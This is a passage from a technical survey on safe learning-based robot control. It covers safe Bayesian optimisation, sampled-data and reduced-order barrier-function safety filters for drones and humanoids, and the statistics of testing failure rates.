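A slope limit L works badly near the edge of stability. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a loop x(k+1) = ax(k), which is stable for a = 0.9999 and unstable for a = 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, the first loop has reduced a deviation to less than 0.01% of its original size, and the second has multiplied it by about 22,000. If the score depends on the final deviation, both L and the kernel norm are very large. A valid value of L would allow only tiny steps, even where the score is smooth.

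In the comparison on 100 functions, LoSBO was safe in every run and performed best. Fiedler and colleagues had calculated L from each true function and added 10 per cent, which gave LoSBO a more accurate value than most designers have. Real-β-SafeOpt received the same L as well as the correct norm, so the comparison was still fair. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

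Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three tuning parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB uses the same safety rule but searches without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on functions with up to ten parameters.

### Estimating the norm or tightening the bound

*PACSBO* (2024) and the 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues estimate B from the trials. The 2025 method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements up to noise and computes their norms. It then discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as B. If the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones, then, with 99 per cent confidence, this B is large enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent. With the paper's settings, the method can discard almost 80 of the 1,000 norms.

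The resulting guarantee is weaker. The band has its own failure probability of 1 per cent, so the proven probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. The method also replaces an assumption about one number with an assumption about the distribution of possible score functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the true distribution for a robot.

In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. The test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the assumption was probably close to true. To explore faster, the method also estimates norms in small regions around earlier trials. The paper's safety argument applies the theorem to each region separately but does not add up the regions' failure probabilities.

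Tokmak and colleagues then changed the simulations of six systems, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, and used the method to adjust the already trained policies. The method stayed safe and improved the reward in all six. SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when given a low norm, for example by crashing the lander, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when given a high one.

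A tighter theorem reduces the price of a given norm bound. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, separate the uncertainty that comes from noise, σ_W, from the rest. For Gaussian noise, their band has a half-width of

B√(σ² − σ_W²) + σ_W√(2 ln(2/δ))

At a setting the robot has just tried, most of the uncertainty comes from noise, and this formula no longer multiplies the noise part by B. In the earlier example with B = 10, the half-width after one trial falls from 1.4 to 0.42, and with β = 2 it would be 0.2.

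Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee, because the bound's probability applies to each setting separately. The analysis also does not yet cover how earlier results determine later trials. The designer still needs B and the right kernel.

### Allowing some unsafe trials

The conformal method of Zhang and colleagues limits the share of unsafe trials by raising β after each unsafe trial and gradually lowering it after safe ones. When β becomes infinite, the optimiser returns to the initial settings, which the designer knew to be safe. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent of 50 trials, and the optimiser starts at β = 0 with the update rate from their synthetic tests. One unsafe trial at the start sends it back to the initial settings for about seven trials.

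In tests with noiseless safety measurements, the correct kernel and a large enough norm bound, the conformal method reached about 84.5 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 83 per cent for SafeOpt. Each method had 20 trials, and the conformal method could use up to two of its trials on unsafe settings.

| Approach | What the designer cannot verify beforehand | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Norm bound and kernel | 30% of runs never started, even with the correct norm |
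| Tighter bound | Norm bound, kernel and Gaussian noise | Probability stated for each setting separately |
| Shortest length scale in a range | The range and a norm bound | Norm bound grows rapidly with the number of gains |
| LoSBO | Slope limit and noise limit | Small steps if the slope limit is high; no proof of finding the optimum |
| Estimated norm | That f resembles the simulated functions; kernel | About 89% proven safety in the published tests |
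| Online conformal calibration | Noise tail, if safety measurements are noisy | Some unsafe trials |

### The case for a constant

SafeOpt with a constant β has worked well on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues cite two successes, a quadrotor study that used β = 2 and a robot-learning study that used β = 3. Their own simulations also show why engineers like the constant. With it, almost every run could start, SafeOpt found good settings, and about 96 per cent of runs had no unsafe trial.

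Safe Bayesian optimisation has since worked on other hardware. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned the coupled speed and current controllers of an electric motor. They report no violations of a hard limit on the motor's signals, which they counted separately from violations of a minimum performance. They state that their safety guarantee depends on valid choices of β, kernel settings, norm bound and noise bound. Tokmak and colleagues tuned two gains of a real rotary pendulum in 30 trials, all of them safe.

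Such experiments are too small to replace a proof. Even if the 30 pendulum trials had been independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 10 per cent per trial. To show with the same confidence that at most 1 per cent of tuning runs include an unsafe trial, an engineer would need 299 complete runs without an unsafe trial.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. If a small robot falls onto a mat, the engineer loses a trial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that, when crashes do so little harm, a method designed to learn from them can explore more aggressively and find better settings than SafeOpt. They describe SafeOpt with a heuristic β as "cautious" rather than safe. Caution may be enough when an engineer can watch the robot and stop a bad trial, but not when the first unsafe trial could injure someone.

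## What if a safety filter runs at a finite rate on a simplified robot model?

The safety proof for a filter often assumes that the filter updates the command continuously and that its model describes the whole robot. In practice, a computer updates the command perhaps 50 or 1,000 times a second, and the model may treat a walking humanoid as a point that slides across the floor.

### The barrier condition in continuous time

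Most barrier filters assume that the command enters the dynamics linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. With h as the barrier function, the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The number α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. If the condition holds at every moment, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. The theorem in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) also requires the command to be a locally Lipschitz function of the state, so it must not jump when the state changes slightly.

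By the chain rule, dh/dt equals ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u. For a proposed command π(x), the filter's optimisation problem is therefore a quadratic programme:

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −αh

The continuous-time filter's constraint is linear in u, so the computer can solve the problem quickly. Barrier conditions designed for discrete time usually lead to a slower, nonlinear problem (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*). Engineers therefore keep running the continuous-time filter at a fixed rate, although its guarantee is then only approximate.

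### Holding a command for too long

Suppose a robot at position x moves with velocity u towards a wall at x = 1, so dx/dt = u and h = 1 − x. The filter limits u to αh. If the controller always asks for more, the filter outputs exactly αh. With continuous updates, the robot slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall. If the computer instead holds each command for T seconds, the robot travels αhT before the next update, and h becomes

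(1 − αT)h

With α = 20 and T = 0.1, the factor is −1. A robot at h = 0.5 receives a command of 10, travels 1 unit and ends at h = −0.5, even though the command passed the check. If the wall is a virtual boundary, the next command is −10, and the robot alternates between the two positions.

In this example, the robot is safe if αT is at most 1, and the filter then enforces the discrete-time barrier condition with γ = αT. The designer can meet this limit by updating the command more often or reducing α. With α = 10, the robot stays safe at ten updates a second, but at h = 0.5 it may move at only half the speed that α = 20 would allow.

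Delays tighten the limit further. If measuring, computing and sending a command takes one full period, each command is based on the value of h from one period earlier. The robot then avoids the wall only if αT is at most 1/4, so at ten updates a second α must not exceed 2.5.

### Adding a margin

If the boundary is curved, the robot can leave the safe region even at low values of α. Suppose a robot with a maximum speed of 1 must stay inside a circle of radius 1, with h = 1 − ‖x‖². On the boundary, a command to move along the tangent at full speed leaves h unchanged at that instant, so the filter allows it. If the computer holds the command for 0.1 seconds, the robot travels in a straight line and ends outside the circle, at h = −0.01.

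Breeden, Garg and Panagou, in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), require dh/dt to exceed −αh by a "controller margin", which bounds the error that can build up between updates. A simple version of this margin follows from Taylor's theorem. If dh/dt can change by at most M per second while the command is constant, and αT is at most 1, a margin of MT/2 is enough. In the circle example, M is 2 and the margin is 0.1. A robot on the boundary then has to steer slightly inwards, and its straight path ends exactly on the circle. A larger margin requires a stronger command, so Breeden and colleagues look for the smallest possible margins.

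Other methods account for the held command in the safety condition. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) constrains the predicted value of h at the next update and adds a margin for the time between updates. Singletary, Chen and Ames, in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020), compute the safe set for a backup controller that holds each command for a full period.

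Designers can also accept a small violation. Bahati, Ong and Ames prove in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) that the robot stays within a set slightly larger than the safe set if its state changes little enough between updates. If the designer gives the filter a smaller safe set, the enlarged version of that set can still fit inside the original.

### When the command barely affects the barrier

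A filter can also fail because the command temporarily has no effect on dh/dt. Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, its motor sets the acceleration u, and h = 1 − p² − 2v². Then

dh/dt = −2pv − 4vu

When the cart is at rest, v is zero and the term with u vanishes, so the filter passes every command. At p = −1, on the edge of the safe set, only accelerations between 0 and about 0.5 keep the cart inside until the next update. If the controller commands −1, the filter passes it and the cart leaves the safe set.

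The filter allows only commands of at least 0.5 while the cart is moving outwards, but it allows −1 once the cart is moving inwards again. The command therefore keeps jumping between −1 and 0.5, which engineers call chattering. Updating the command more often makes each excursion smaller but doesn't stop the jumping.

The usual definition of a barrier function rules out such states by requiring a relative degree of one, which means that the command appears in the first time derivative of h everywhere. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* that designers often fail to check this. If a robot has several state variables and one command that always pushes the state in the same direction, no bounded safe set with a smooth barrier function meets the requirement, because the push must run along the boundary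 at some point instead of across it.

The filter can also become inactive near these states. If ∇h·g is very small, only a very large command could violate the condition, so every command within the motor's limits passes.

Brunke, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an elliptical safe set and a linear model identified from a quadrotor. The controller commanded a constant −0.1. The filter updated the command 1,000 times a second, but its output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. The filter used the exact model of the simulated system, so model mismatch cannot explain the failure.

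They then tried three remedies. The first adds a penalty for departing from a known safe backup command, which grows as the command's effect on h shrinks:

(r / 2‖∇h·g‖²) · ‖u − π_safe(x)‖²

Here r sets the weight of the penalty and π_safe is the backup controller. This needs almost no extra computation, but the backup must eventually return the robot to states where the filter works, or the robot will follow the backup for ever.

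Another remedy rotates or shifts the safe set so that the filter is inactive only where the original controller is already safe. The designer has to check that the function defining the new set is still a valid barrier. The last remedy replaces the ellipse with several straight boundaries, chosen so that the command always affects each of them. This makes the safe set smaller.

They tested all three on a small quadrotor that could move only vertically. Its controller applied 5 per cent less thrust than hovering required, and the filter had to keep the quadrotor off the floor.

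| Filter | Simulation, 1,000 updates a second | Quadrotor, one update every 0.167 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Chattering; left the safe set | Chattering; left the safe set |
| Penalty towards a backup command | No chattering or violation | Slight chattering; no violation |
| Rotated safe set | No chattering or violation | No chattering or violation |
| Several straight boundaries | No violation | No chattering; briefly left the new set but stayed in the original |

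The standard filter's thrust correction varied between −14 and +37 per cent of the quadrotor's weight. The same pattern appeared in simulation, which suggests that filter inactivity caused the variation, but the flight also involved model errors and delays. Brunke and colleagues name both model mismatch and the long sampling time as possible causes of the brief violations with straight boundaries, and the test cannot separate the two.

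### How fast the filter has to run

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig prevent inactivity by using several barrier functions together. A single barrier may be insensitive to the command in some states, but the designer chooses the barriers so that at least one is sensitive to it in every state. For a cart like the one above, they used two overlapping ellipses centred at different velocities.

They also derive a bound on the sampling time. If the filter moves the boundary inwards by d, in units of h, the robot stays in the original safe set provided that

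T ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + αdL / (L_π M v))

Here v is the highest speed at which the state can change, L bounds how strongly the dynamics vary with the state, L_π bounds how strongly the controller's command varies with the state, and M bounds ‖∇h·g‖. With several barriers, the designer uses the strictest bound.

During one period the state moves by at most v(e^(LT) − 1)/L, and the outdated command can make dh/dt wrong by up to L_π M times that distance. The formula limits T so that this error is no larger than αd, the reserve created by moving the boundary inwards. For the robot that drives towards a wall, the bound reduces to T ≤ d/v, which means the robot may travel no further than d between updates. At 1 metre per second and ten updates a second, it needs a margin of 10 centimetres.

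Chattering makes the bound useless because, when a tiny change in the state makes the command jump, L_π is huge and the permitted sampling time is practically zero. Brunke and colleagues found no boundary shift that satisfied the theorem for their single-barrier filter, so they tested the filter without one.

In simulation, the two-barrier filter kept the system safe at 10,000 updates a second, with boundary shifts of 0.0002 and 0.0007. At 100 updates a second, the theorem required such large shifts that the quadratic programme had no solution. The filter then ran without the shifts, and so without the guarantee, but performed almost as well as before. On a real quadrotor, at 60 updates a second, two barriers kept the flight safe, while a single barrier led to oscillation and safety violations.

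In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) give a rule of thumb that sampling has a negligible effect at about 1,000 updates a second but can cause noticeable violations or chattering at about 50. The simulation that chattered at 1,000 updates a second is a counterexample. A fast filter is reliable only if the command also has enough influence on the barrier.

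### When the robot has yet to reach the commanded speed

Even a safety filter that runs in continuous time can fail if its model leaves out part of the robot's dynamics. A kinematic filter chooses a safe velocity and assumes the robot reaches it immediately. But another controller has to accelerate the robot's mass, so the actual velocity differs from the commanded one by a tracking error e.

Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle, so that an error of 1 metre per second changes dh/dt by at most 1 metre per second. Then

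dh/dt ≥ −αh − ‖e‖

If the tracking error never exceeds ε, a robot that starts within the limit can violate it by at most ε/α. For an error of 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, that is 5 centimetres. The designer can move the boundary inwards by this amount to compensate.

No permanent margin is necessary if the error dies away quickly enough. If ‖e‖ is at most Ee^(−λt), integrating the inequality shows that the robot stays safe as long as

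λ > α and h(0) ≥ E/(λ − α)

For E = 0.5 metres per second, λ = 7 and α = 2, the robot has to start at least 10 centimetres from the obstacle.

However, the commanded velocity changes as the robot approaches, which keeps creating new tracking error. Suppose the filter commands a speed of αh towards a wall at distance h, and the robot closes the gap between its actual and commanded speed at rate λ. If the robot starts at the commanded speed, it avoids hitting the wall only if λ is at least 4α. A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to remove most of a speed error has λ = 5, so α can be at most 1.25.

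Reduced-order models extend this idea to robots with many joints. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (2024) assumes the designer has an interface that translates the simple model's commands into commands for the full robot, and a simulation function that relates the motion of the two. Safety carries over from the simple model to the full robot only if both exist.

*Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (De Sa and Ames, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for extending a bounded safe set for a reduced model to a smooth safe set for the full system. The conditions require a copy of the reduced safe set inside the full state space to be asymptotically stable, but do not require any particular rate of convergence. The paper also proves that some mechanical systems cannot track certain safe kinematic models, for topological reasons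 that better tuning would not remove.

### Learning the error of the simple model

Designers often don't know how large the tracking error will be, but they can measure it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, did this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. Their safety filter treats the robot as a point with a heading:

x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt(u(k) + d(k))

The command u consists of a walking velocity and a turning rate. The residual d is the difference between this simple motion and the robot's actual motion, so it includes both model mismatch and tracking error. Yang and colleagues recorded about six minutes of obstacle-free walking with each of two controllers. They trained a neural network to generate plausible values of d from the last four states and commands.

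SHIELD first corrects the command for the average residual and then requires

E[h(x(k+1))] ≥ αh(x(k)), with 0 < α < 1

Unlike in the continuous-time condition, a larger α here makes the robot more cautious. Since an average can hide bad outcomes, a theorem bounds the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within K steps by

exp(αᴷh(0)/δ) · (σ²K/λ)^(λ/δ²), where λ = αᴷh(0)δ + σ²K

This bound holds if, at every step, the variance of the next h given the history so far is below σ², and h never falls more than δ below its expected value. With h(0) = 1, K = 10, α = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the bound is 1.2 per cent. If the true σ is 0.1, it rises to 22 per cent.

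Yang and colleagues estimate σ from their recorded data and δ from the largest footstep they measured. The filter also computes the expected value of h from the learned distribution rather than the true one. Close to an obstacle, the filter makes the robot brake and turn in ways that may be rare in obstacle-free walking, so the network could be least accurate where safety matters most. On the robot, the filter ran 100 times a second, but the network updated its estimate of the residual only 0.83 times a second, so each estimate was used for about 120 commands.

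The theory covers a single obstacle and only the moments when the filter updates, not the time between them. For longer runs, it adds up the risks of successive blocks of K steps. If a block has ten steps and lasts a tenth of a second, one minute contains 600 blocks, so the risk per block must stay below about 0.0017 per cent to keep the total for that minute below 1 per cent.

In 100 simulated runs with heavy-tailed disturbances, Yang and colleagues found a violation rate well below the target. However, they counted the share of time steps in violation, while the theorem bounds the chance of any violation within a block. The share of time steps can be much lower than that chance.

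With a filter that lacked the learned residual, the G1 either hit obstacles or moved so cautiously that it took almost twice as long to reach its goal. With SHIELD, it got past the same obstacles without contact. Both filters used the same point model, which suggests that the unmodelled residual caused the collisions. Yang and colleagues do not report failure rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

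### Filtering a humanoid's whole body

A filter that uses a point model cannot stop a humanoid's hand from hitting a table. Morton and colleagues model the whole body instead. Their robot, also a G1, follows reference motions using a tracker, a neural network that turns each motion into joint commands. A kinematic filter can make the reference motion safe before the tracker receives it, and a dynamic filter can correct the joint torques afterwards.

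The simulations covered two tasks. In one, the reference motion would make the robot's arms collide, and in the other it would drive a hand into a table. Each method had 100 trials with each of two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, and the trials varied the speed of the motion and the constraint. The results table gives the average for TWIST2 first, then SONIC.

| Filter | Arms: frames in violation | Table: frames in violation | Table: greatest depth |
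|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% / 37.7% | 20.6% / 18.9% | 424 mm / 253 mm |
| Kinematic | 8.5% / 7.5% | 12.6% / 7.6% | 100 mm / 65 mm |
| Dynamic | 0.35% / 1.24% | 0.28% / 3.10% | 0.1 mm / 6 mm |
| Both | 0.02% / 0.00% | 0.05% / 0.29% | 0.02 mm / 0.25 mm |

The kinematic filter made the reference motion safe, but the robot overshot it. Morton and colleagues can therefore attribute this filter's remaining violations mainly to tracking error. The dynamic filter acts after the tracker, so overshoot matters less. Model mismatch did not cause its remaining violations, because it had an exact model of the simulated robot. They could come from sampling, torque limits or the penalty that lets the solver relax a constraint when it finds no feasible command. The experiment did not vary these three factors separately.

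On the real robot, the dynamic filter alone allowed small violations, especially during fast motion. Morton and colleagues attribute these violations to imperfect modelling, but they also list delays and sensor noise among the differences from the simulation. The hardware test therefore does not show how much each factor contributed.

### Ignoring the feet on the ground

Morton and colleagues more clearly isolated one modelling error, a kinematic filter that ignores the contact between the robot's feet and the floor. They gave the robot a reference motion in which it leans so far forward that it would fall over. The barrier function required its centre of mass to stay above its feet. The filter computed a motion that kept the centre of mass in place but lifted the feet off the ground. When they forced the feet to stay on the floor without changing the filter's model, the motion violated the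 barrier condition.

A simple case with two joint velocities, a and b, shows how a filter with a simplified model can allow unsafe motion. Suppose the filter calculates dh/dt as a + b and requires it to be at least zero. The controller proposes a = −1 and b = 0. The smallest correction gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which seems safe because the sum is zero. But if contact with the floor prevents the second joint from moving, the true b is zero and the true dh/dt is −0.5. A filter with the correct model would set a to zero.

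The mathematics is the same for a full humanoid. If N is the matrix that removes all motion the contacts prevent, the robot moves at N times the commanded joint velocity, so the filter must use N when it computes dh/dt. The cause of the violation is clear here because the motion was calculated kinematically, without a tracker. Morton and colleagues attribute the violation to the mismatch between the two models.

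Including the contacts creates a different problem when the robot needs to step. If an obstacle approaches a standing robot and the filter's model keeps both feet fixed, the robot may have no safe motion left. Morton and colleagues address this by using a second filter, based on a simple walking model, to determine when the robot should move its feet. They report that this works in most cases but does not give a firm guarantee.

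### Training the tracker with the filter

A tracker that has never trained with a filter can also work against it. If the reference motion passes through an obstacle, the filter pushes the hand away, the tracking error grows, and the tracker pushes the hand back. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CoFiT, which continues the tracker's training with the filter switched on. The tracker receives information about the nearest constraint and the filter's past corrections. It loses reward if it proposes an unsafe command, if it needs a large correction, or if the solver has to relax a constraint.

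CoFiT was tested on a G1 robot that had to reach towards a basketball, using a reference motion that entered the zone around the ball. For comparison, the same trackers were trained further without a filter. Every version was then tested in ten trials with the filter active at 50 updates a second.

| Tracker | Further training | Time in violation | Trials stopped by the operator | Tracking error |
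|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2 | Without the filter | 46.85% | 5 of 10 | 9.4 cm |
| TWIST2 | CoFiT | 8.13% | 0 of 10 | 7.6 cm |
| SONIC | Without the filter | 7.64% | 0 of 10 | 5.5 cm |
| SONIC | CoFiT | 5.24% | 0 of 10 | 12.2 cm |

The drop from 7.64 to 5.24 per cent is therefore not a before-and-after comparison of one tracker. It could also be due to chance. The standard deviations across trials were 3.4 and 2.8 percentage points, so the 2.4-point difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The improvement for TWIST2 is much clearer.

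Mohnot and colleagues define time in violation as the share of recorded samples with negative physical clearance. On the real robot, the filter kept a buffer of about 4 centimetres around the ball. By this definition, entering the buffer should not count as a violation, but they do not state how they applied it in the hardware tests. If the buffer did count, some of the recorded violations involved no contact. Even with the buffer, the SONIC version without CoFiT lightly touched the ball in one of the trials they show.

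For each tracker, both versions used the same robot, filter and update rate, so the difference between them reflects the training. The violations that remained with CoFiT are harder to explain. Mohnot and colleagues name commands held between updates, model uncertainty and relaxed constraints as possible causes, and do not claim an unconditional guarantee.

In simulated scenes with household obstacles, CoFiT spent less time in violation than trackers trained with the filter but without the extra information and penalties. For TWIST2, it cut the share of time in violation from 19.3 to 1.7 per cent, while the information about constraints and corrections alone cut it to 5.0 per cent. For SONIC, the full method reduced it only from 14.2 to 11.3 per cent.

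## How can one tell whether a broken assumption matters?

Many robots stay safe even though their safety proofs no longer apply, usually because another part of the design is more cautious than necessary and this extra margin makes up for the neglected error. An engineer who relies on the margin needs to know how large it is and whether it will last.

### Margins that cover neglected errors

Consider a drone that descends towards the floor at 2 metres per second. In still air, its motors can slow it by 4 metres per second squared. Its safety filter allows for a disturbance of up to 2 metres per second squared, which leaves a braking rate of 2, so the filter starts to brake 1 metre above the floor. The designer chose this allowance with only wind in mind, but the drone has four sources of error:

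| Source of error | Largest effect (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Wind | 0.5 |
| Linearised thrust curve | 0.4 |
| Delayed and held commands | 0.3 |
| Sideways motion missing from the model | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.4 |

If all four errors push the drone downwards at once, it still brakes at 2.6 metres per second squared and stops within 77 centimetres. After some weeks of calm flights, somebody lowers the allowance to 1 so that the drone can work closer to the floor. The filter then starts braking at 67 centimetres, and if the four errors coincide, the drone hits the floor at about 0.7 metres per second.

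The margin therefore protects the drone only while it exceeds the sum of the errors. The crash may take a long time because independent errors rarely peak together. If they combine like standard deviations, they total about 0.73, which is below the new allowance of 1.

Frequent feedback also compensates for neglected errors. An unmodelled acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared moves the drone by 70 centimetres in a second but by less than a centimetre in a tenth of a second, so a controller that corrects often can keep the error small. This works only while the motors have thrust to spare, which they don't during emergency braking because they already run at full power.

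For a set of quadrotor experiments, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues modelled the drone as a point that moves up and down (*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, 2017). For one flight they allowed for a disturbance of 2 metres per second squared in either direction, which they say amply covered the error of this simple model. A margin can also be part of a proof. Schoellig and colleagues mention networks that imitate a model predictive controller and still satisfy the constraints, because the design includes a robustness margin that has been checked against the imitation error.

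### Testing one approximation at a time

An experimenter can measure the effect of an approximation by running the same controller with and without it on a system whose true dynamics are known. In practice, that system is a simulation, because a real robot adds errors that the experimenter cannot remove.

Suppose 8 of 200 runs violate a constraint with the approximation and 2 of 200 without it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the failure rates are 1.7 to 7.7 per cent with the approximation and 0.1 to 3.6 per cent without it. If the approximation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

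The experimenter can learn more from the same number of runs by giving the versions with and without the approximation the same starting states and noise. Suppose two runs fail without the approximation, and the same two and six others fail with it. The approximation has then caused six extra failures and prevented none. If it made failure no more or less likely, the probability that all six differences would go the same way is 2/64, or about 3 per cent. Repeating the test with smaller margins shows how much of the margin the approximation uses up.

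Benchmarks can provide a known system. Brunke and colleagues released safe-control-gym, an open-source benchmark that uses a physics-based simulation. However, their quadrotor comparison changed other things besides the linearisation, and comparisons in Safety Gym are between whole algorithms, so neither isolates the effect of a single approximation.

Some of the experiments in earlier sections came closer to a controlled test:

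| Approximation | Closest comparison | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Linearisation remainder left out of a tube | Frauenknecht and colleagues computed the tube with and without it | Violation counts for a robot that plans with each tube |
| Constant β in SafeOpt | Fiedler and colleagues ran both versions on the same artificial functions | Functions known to resemble a real robot's scores |
| Model errors treated as independent | Hewing and colleagues simulated constant and changing errors | A controller and a learned model |
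| Calibration data treated as exchangeable | Barber and colleagues shuffled their electricity data | A robot that influences its own data |
| Foot contact ignored | Morton and colleagues held the feet on the floor without changing the filter's model | Failure rates over many motions |
| Linearised cost in CPO | Comparisons with other algorithms | A version of CPO that differs only in the linearisation |

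### How many successful runs are enough?

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, an engineer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The upper limit on the failure rate is then

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, the engineer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 runs, which rounds up to 299. A limit of one in a million takes about three million runs.

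A failure does not have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. A theorem by Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, includes the general condition for k failures in N independent samples:

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N, ε is the claimed limit on the failure rate and 1 − β is the confidence. To claim a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the engineer needs 473 runs if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail.

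The engineer has to set the rules for the count before starting. Someone who restarts the count after every failure, without changing the robot, will eventually see 299 clean runs in a row even if the robot fails in 5 per cent of runs. A real repair justifies a new count, but the earlier runs are then no longer evidence.

Correlated runs provide less evidence than independent ones. A robot might complete 300 runs without failure in 30 sessions of ten, with one battery and one payload per session. If the battery and payload alone determine whether it fails, the engineer has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. If runs in the same session have a weaker correlation of 0.2, a common approximation is to divide the number of runs by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which gives a limit of about 2.8 per cent.

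The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. If 5 per cent of the robot's later work takes place in conditions the test did not include, and the robot might always fail there, the overall limit rises from 1 to about 6 per cent. More runs under the test conditions can't lower the overall limit below 5 per cent.

### Checking the model during operation

Some robots test their model while they run, which can reveal changes that nobody anticipated. Fisac and colleagues do this with a Gaussian process (GP) that learns the difference d between a drone's measured vertical acceleration and the acceleration its simple model predicts. A computer uses the GP's 95 per cent interval for d to calculate the states from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling for any d in that interval. The learning controller can issue any command inside this safe set, and a safe controller takes over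 at the boundary.

Recalculating the safe set can take seconds or minutes, during which the drone relies on an interval from older data. New measurements meanwhile update the GP's mean m and standard deviation s. The drone uses them to compute the probability that d at its current state still lies in the old interval, from d₋ to d₊:

λ = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If λ falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over even if the drone is well inside the safe set. For example, an interval of ±2 metres per second squared has a probability of 95 per cent if m is 0 and s is 1.02. If new measurements move the mean to 1.5 and s stays the same, λ drops to 69 per cent.

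Wind, a wrong mass and a linearised thrust curve all contribute to d, so the drone's check can detect their combined effect without identifying the cause of the mismatch.

In one experiment, the drone started with a cautious disturbance interval of ±1.5 metres per second squared. After ten seconds it switched to an interval learned from its first measurements, which was inaccurate and made the safe set too large. The drone then kept measuring disturbances close to the edge of the new interval, and the check repeatedly kept it away from the floor. After a further update, based on 20 seconds of data, it could fly low again.

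In another experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into a flight. With the check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. Without it, the drone hit the floor repeatedly, even though its safety controller was still running and allowed for disturbances of ±2 metres per second squared. The two flights differed only in the check, which makes this a controlled test, but one flight of each kind is too few to estimate a failure rate.

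The check guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the safe controller will not reduce the drone's calculated safety at its current state. Fisac and colleagues also derive a version that bounds the probability of staying safe for all time. That version requires computing the joint probability that d stays within its interval at many states, and the numerical methods they considered could handle only about 25 states at once. They therefore used the local check in flight and describe it as a useful heuristic.

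The drone also has to measure the mismatch while it can still escape. It had time to react to the fan because the effect grew gradually as it descended, but a sudden collision with a cable would not give it that time. The choice of threshold matters too. If it is close to 95 per cent, small deviations trigger the safe controller, and if it is much lower, the drone may react too late.

Faster recalculation shortens the time the drone relies on an old interval. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) reports that a new method cut the average time to update the safe set from 2.60 seconds to 0.13 in simulation, when the disturbance did not shift.

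Other monitors flag unfamiliar states, using a GP's uncertainty or, like UPSi, the disagreement between networks. But such a monitor could miss the fan. If a drone has often flown half a metre above the floor, the GP has plenty of data from that height, so its uncertainty there stays small when the air starts to move.

False alarms limit how sensitive any monitor can be. If a monitor runs 100 times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of checks, it interrupts the robot about once a second. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm prevents this but delays real alarms.

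### Correcting a learned safety function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the method behind these safe sets, gives every state a value V. In a collision problem, V is the smallest clearance from the obstacle along the robot's best available trajectory. If V is zero or less, no sequence of commands avoids a collision. Computing V on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so DeepReach trains a neural network to satisfy the differential equation that defines V. However, the network can assign positive values to unsafe states.

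Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the network's values by sampling.

1. Draw N random states from the current safe set.
2. Simulate the robot from each one, using the controller that the network implies.
3. If any of these runs collides, find the highest learned value among their starting states and call it δ.
4. Keep only the states with values above δ and repeat with fresh samples until no run collides.

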